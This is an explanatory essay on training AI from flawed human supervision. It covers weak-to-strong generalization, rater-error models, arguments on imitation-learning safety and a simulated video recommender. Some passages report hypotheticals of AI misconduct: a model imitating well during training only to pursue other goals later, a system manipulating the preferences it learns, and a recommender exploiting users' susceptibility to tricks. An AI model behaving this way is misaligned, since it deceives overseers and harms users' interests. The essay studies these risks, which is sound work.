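If people one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, their labels will contain errors that the systems could avoid. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of the human supervisors. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They hoped the larger model would "learn the intent of the supervisor, but not to imitate its mistakes".

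They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy when it is trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student scores 70 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

On 22 language tasks, including questions about ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the weakest supervisor, they recovered about a quarter. That share rose to nearly 80 percent when Burns and colleagues added a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels.

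Chess puzzles, where the models had to find the first move of the solution, were harder. Students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of the performance gap, but students close in size to their supervisors could recover more than 40 percent. Training in small steps, with each model labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one, improved results. Results were worst on the task closest to learning values, predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Students usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap on that task.

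Burns and colleagues think students can outperform their supervisors because large models already know a great deal about these tasks, so the labels only need to bring that knowledge out. One experiment supports this by showing that fine-tuning on the supervisors' flawed labels made the correct answer easier to read from the model's activations. A linear probe trained on correct answers was right 72 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 78 percent after.

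The students still copied some of their supervisors' errors. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they shared some wrong answers. The largest students copied the fewest errors, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when the supervisors are human. Training on human writing strongly rewards a model for learning the errors people make, while little in a large model's training rewards it for learning a small model's errors.

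In chess, labels from weak human players would be a harder test than labels from a small model. Suppose 1100-rated players supplied the puzzle answers for a student model that had already learned from millions of Lichess games. The student could fit those labels very well by predicting what an 1100-rated player would do, which Maia-2 can already do.

### Which errors the student inherits

Researchers have explained the student's advantage by its greater capacity, by training that keeps it simple, or by stopping before it has absorbed all the errors, according to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out a simple case exactly. They divide the supervisor's error into a part u that the student is able to represent and a part v that it is not. For certain linear models, the average squared errors are then

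supervisor: u² + v²

student: A + u²

where A is the error that the student would make even with perfect labels. The student beats its supervisor when v² is larger than A. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. Knowing how accurate supervisors are is therefore not enough to predict what a student will learn from them.

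Under this theory, a student that can represent every error would filter out none. If passers-by avoid a man because he looks homeless, a large language model can easily represent that prejudice, so it would inherit the prejudice in full. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer errors, but their training was short and the errors came from small models.

Tests on medical images suggest that systematic errors in training labels often do more harm than random ones. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) compared labels from an AI system with correct labels corrupted at random to the same error rate. On tissue images, with 27 percent of labels wrong, the model trained on the AI system's labels scored 0.84 and the one trained on randomly corrupted labels scored 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference was larger for skin lesions, but for chest X-rays the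 AI system's errors did slightly less harm than random ones.

Models can also make errors when unusual examples are too rare in their training data. For instance, a model that has seen cows only in pastures may recognise them by the grass. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, show for a simplified model that a student with enough labels always improves on its teacher if unusual cases are equally common in the teacher's and the student's training data. If their shares differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference and can vanish. The student improved when it was retrained on the examples it was most confident about, and nobody had to mark which cases were unusual.

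Students also gain more from supervisors who make different mistakes from their own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues build on a measure that corrects agreement for chance:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time and make unrelated mistakes will both be right or both be wrong in 82 percent of cases. If they match in 91 percent, k is 0.5, because their agreement is halfway between the level expected by chance and 100 percent. Goel and colleagues found that, across 12 pairs of models, the student gained more on tasks where it resembled its supervisor less. They also found that language models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved, so using one capable model to supervise another may leave their shared errors in place.

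The largest reported improvement came from nine Claude agents that Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set to search for better training methods. On chat preferences, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best method that two of the researchers had tuned by hand. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how the weak teacher's error rate varied from case to case and combined this estimate with the strong model's judgement. This is the kind of error model Christiano asks for, applied to a teacher instead of a chess player.

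Not all the methods carried over to other problems. The best one also worked for mathematics and code, but another failed on code. When the researchers tried the error-model method on a larger production system, the improvement was within the margin of noise. The agents could also submit answers as often as they liked and see a score based on the correct labels. Nobody has correct labels for the man on the pavement, so nobody could calculate a PGR there or improve it by trial and error.

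### Raters who err and raters who disagree

Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to do about the man, and 70 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B. A standard reward model, which uses the same formula as T-REX, would give A a reward about 0.85 higher than B's, whatever the reason for the split. All the raters might slightly prefer A but choose inconsistently, or 70 percent might hold one moral view and 30 percent another. Or the 30 percent might be paramedics who know that following A would endanger the man. The chatbot should give answer A if the raters are inconsistent, and B if the 30 percent are paramedics. If the split is moral, it might do best to explain both views.

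*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes treating labelling errors as structured, and separates those caused by ambiguous questions, raters' lasting tendencies, and inconsistency within one person. Asking the same people again would help identify inconsistent raters, because their answers would change. It wouldn't distinguish the paramedics from a minority with firm moral views, because both groups would mostly repeat their answers.

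One family of methods estimates how reliable raters are from how often they agree. Let e be a rater's share of right answers minus their share of wrong ones, and let c₁₂ be how often raters 1 and 2 agree minus how often they disagree. If their mistakes are independent, c₁₂ = e₁ × e₂, and with three raters

e₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

For example, if the three values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, then e₁² is 0.64 and e₁ is 0.8, so rater 1 is right 90 percent of the time. We can calculate this without knowing the correct answers. But e₁ could equally be −0.8, which would make rater 1 wrong 90 percent of the time. To rule this out, we have to assume that people are usually right, just as we have to assume that the chess player is trying to win.

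Independence matters even more. Suppose rater 1 is right 90 percent of the time, while raters 2 and 3 always agree with each other and are right 70 percent of the time. Then c₁₂ and c₁₃ are both 0.32 and c₂₃ is 1. The method would estimate that raters 2 and 3 are always right and that rater 1 is right only 66 percent of the time. ILEED could likewise overrate chess players who fall into the same trap.

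Li and Cai show why more data of this kind doesn't help. If we add any amount to the assumed truth and subtract it from every rater's error, all the ratings stay the same. Comparing raters therefore shows how they differ, but not what they all get wrong. Errors shared by a group can also be larger than they look. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gives the example of men judging how women would see a case of harassment. The men may think too little about the women who would mind most, and may also judge by their own higher threshold. If each bias is −1, the squared error is (−1 − 1)² = 4, twice the total from squaring each bias separately and adding the results.

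A few correct answers can resolve much of this. In Li and Cai's theory, the number needed to decide how far to trust each supervisor depends on how many differences between supervisors remain unresolved, and five supervisors leave at most four. This is encouraging for the paramedics, since doctors can supply correct answers about first aid. For moral questions, we might use cases where nearly everyone agrees, such as whether it is wrong to rob the man while he is unconscious. But people who agree about robbery may still disagree about whether to stop, so easy cases may not help much in deciding whom to trust on hard ones.

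### Copying people as they are

If errors are hard to identify, one option is to leave them in the demonstrations. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that this would probably not lead to the gravest risk, human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they did. A program that took control and let people die out would therefore imitate humans very poorly, and training pushes an advanced imitator to imitate them well.

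Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, of which the closest to this subject comes from the AI researcher David Krueger. He argues that pursuing a goal as well as possible is often a simpler idea than pursuing it as a person would, so an imitator might adopt the simpler idea and go to extremes that no person would. The program would then recover the goal without the human limits. Correction aims for this result in chess, but it would be a disaster for anyone relying on human restraint. Cohen and Hutter reply that no recorded human has pursued a goal by taking over the world, so the data would contradict the simpler idea.

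The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that a program able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which might pursue its own goals. Cohen and Hutter answer that the program only has to simulate the rather lazy planning that people do, and that it can work out a plan without carrying it out. They also consider an objection adapted from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, that part of the program might imitate well during training only so that it can pursue other goals later. They reply that training would gradually remove a part that adds nothing to accuracy, though they admit that this argument isn't conclusive and may depend on how the network is built.

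The defence is fairly persuasive for a faithful imitator, but it gives little assurance beyond survival. A perfect copy of the hundred passers-by would still leave the man on the pavement 95 times in a hundred. The copy also has to stay faithful, and lowering the sampling temperature or adding a reward changes it. Cohen and Hutter themselves consider long-term planners trained by reinforcement learning dangerous. And because no human has ever controlled humanity, there is no record of how people would behave if they could. An imitator running as millions of fast copies might therefore have no human example to follow.

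Plain imitation is a good policy if the copy is accurate in the situations where people use it, the people it copies show restraint in those situations, and human-level performance is good enough.

### Inferring the goal, or asking

A system that infers people's goals and corrects for their errors could do better than they do, but only with a sound model of those errors. It also requires people to want something definite, and Christiano suspects that progress in cognitive science may show that the question of what a person really wants "wasn't well defined". In the case of the man on the pavement, the system could at least start by correcting factual mistakes. If it knew he was ill, it could tell the people who thought he was asleep, and many of them would presumably turn back. The system would not have to decide what they owe him.

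We could ask people what they value instead, but their answers need interpreting too, because, as Gorman and Armstrong note, people often don't say what they really want. Suppose that 95 percent of those who believe they should stop for a stranger say so when asked, but so do 80 percent of those who don't, because it is the respectable answer. If we start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a person believes it, a yes raises that probability to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or 54 percent. If anonymity cuts the 80 percent to 30, a yes raises it to 76 percent. To calculate either figure, we have to know how honestly people answer.

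People can also change their minds on reflection. Someone who walked past may decide the next day that it was wrong, and may want a machine to follow that judgement instead of the original behaviour. Similarly, Gorman and Armstrong suggest that people might want their preferences idealised, for example by removing unconscious prejudices and fears. Relying on reflection works if it tends to improve people's judgements by their own standards and nobody steers it. But an AI system could steer it. Gorman and Armstrong cite research showing that a program which learns its objective while pursuing it can have an incentive to manipulate what it learns.

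A reader commenting on Christiano's essay suggests protecting people's ability to choose for themselves when it remains unclear what they want. If the man on the pavement is conscious, that could mean asking him whether he wants help.

### Describing values and acting on them

A language model may be able to explain what various moral traditions say about strangers, and to predict that most people will walk past them. Neither ability determines how it will act. Codex could have written better code than it did, and Maia-2 still encodes the threat to a queen when it predicts that a beginner will lose the queen. Cohen and Hutter make the same point about reinforcement learners, which could work out what people want but choose their actions to maximise reward.

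Gorman and Armstrong illustrate the difference with a simulated video service. Each user has five numbers for what they enjoy and five for the tricks that work on them, such as cliffhangers, and each video has ten matching numbers. If D is the distance between the user and the video in enjoyment and T the distance in tricks, the user watches to the end with probability

exp(−D² − T²)

The benefit to the user is 10 − 100D², where zero means they would have done just as well spending the time on something else. Tricks therefore help keep people watching but add nothing to the benefit.

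A system that knew all ten numbers and chose the video most likely to keep the user watching succeeded about 77 percent of the time, and left users worse off by 2.4 points on average. A system that chose the video the user would like best kept them watching only 46 percent of the time, but left them about 3 points better off. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that knowing people's irrationalities makes an AI system more dangerous than knowing their values does, and that learning values directly would be better than working them out from biases and behaviour. But both systems knew exactly what the user enjoyed, and the first used that knowledge to keep people watching while the second used it to choose something they would like.
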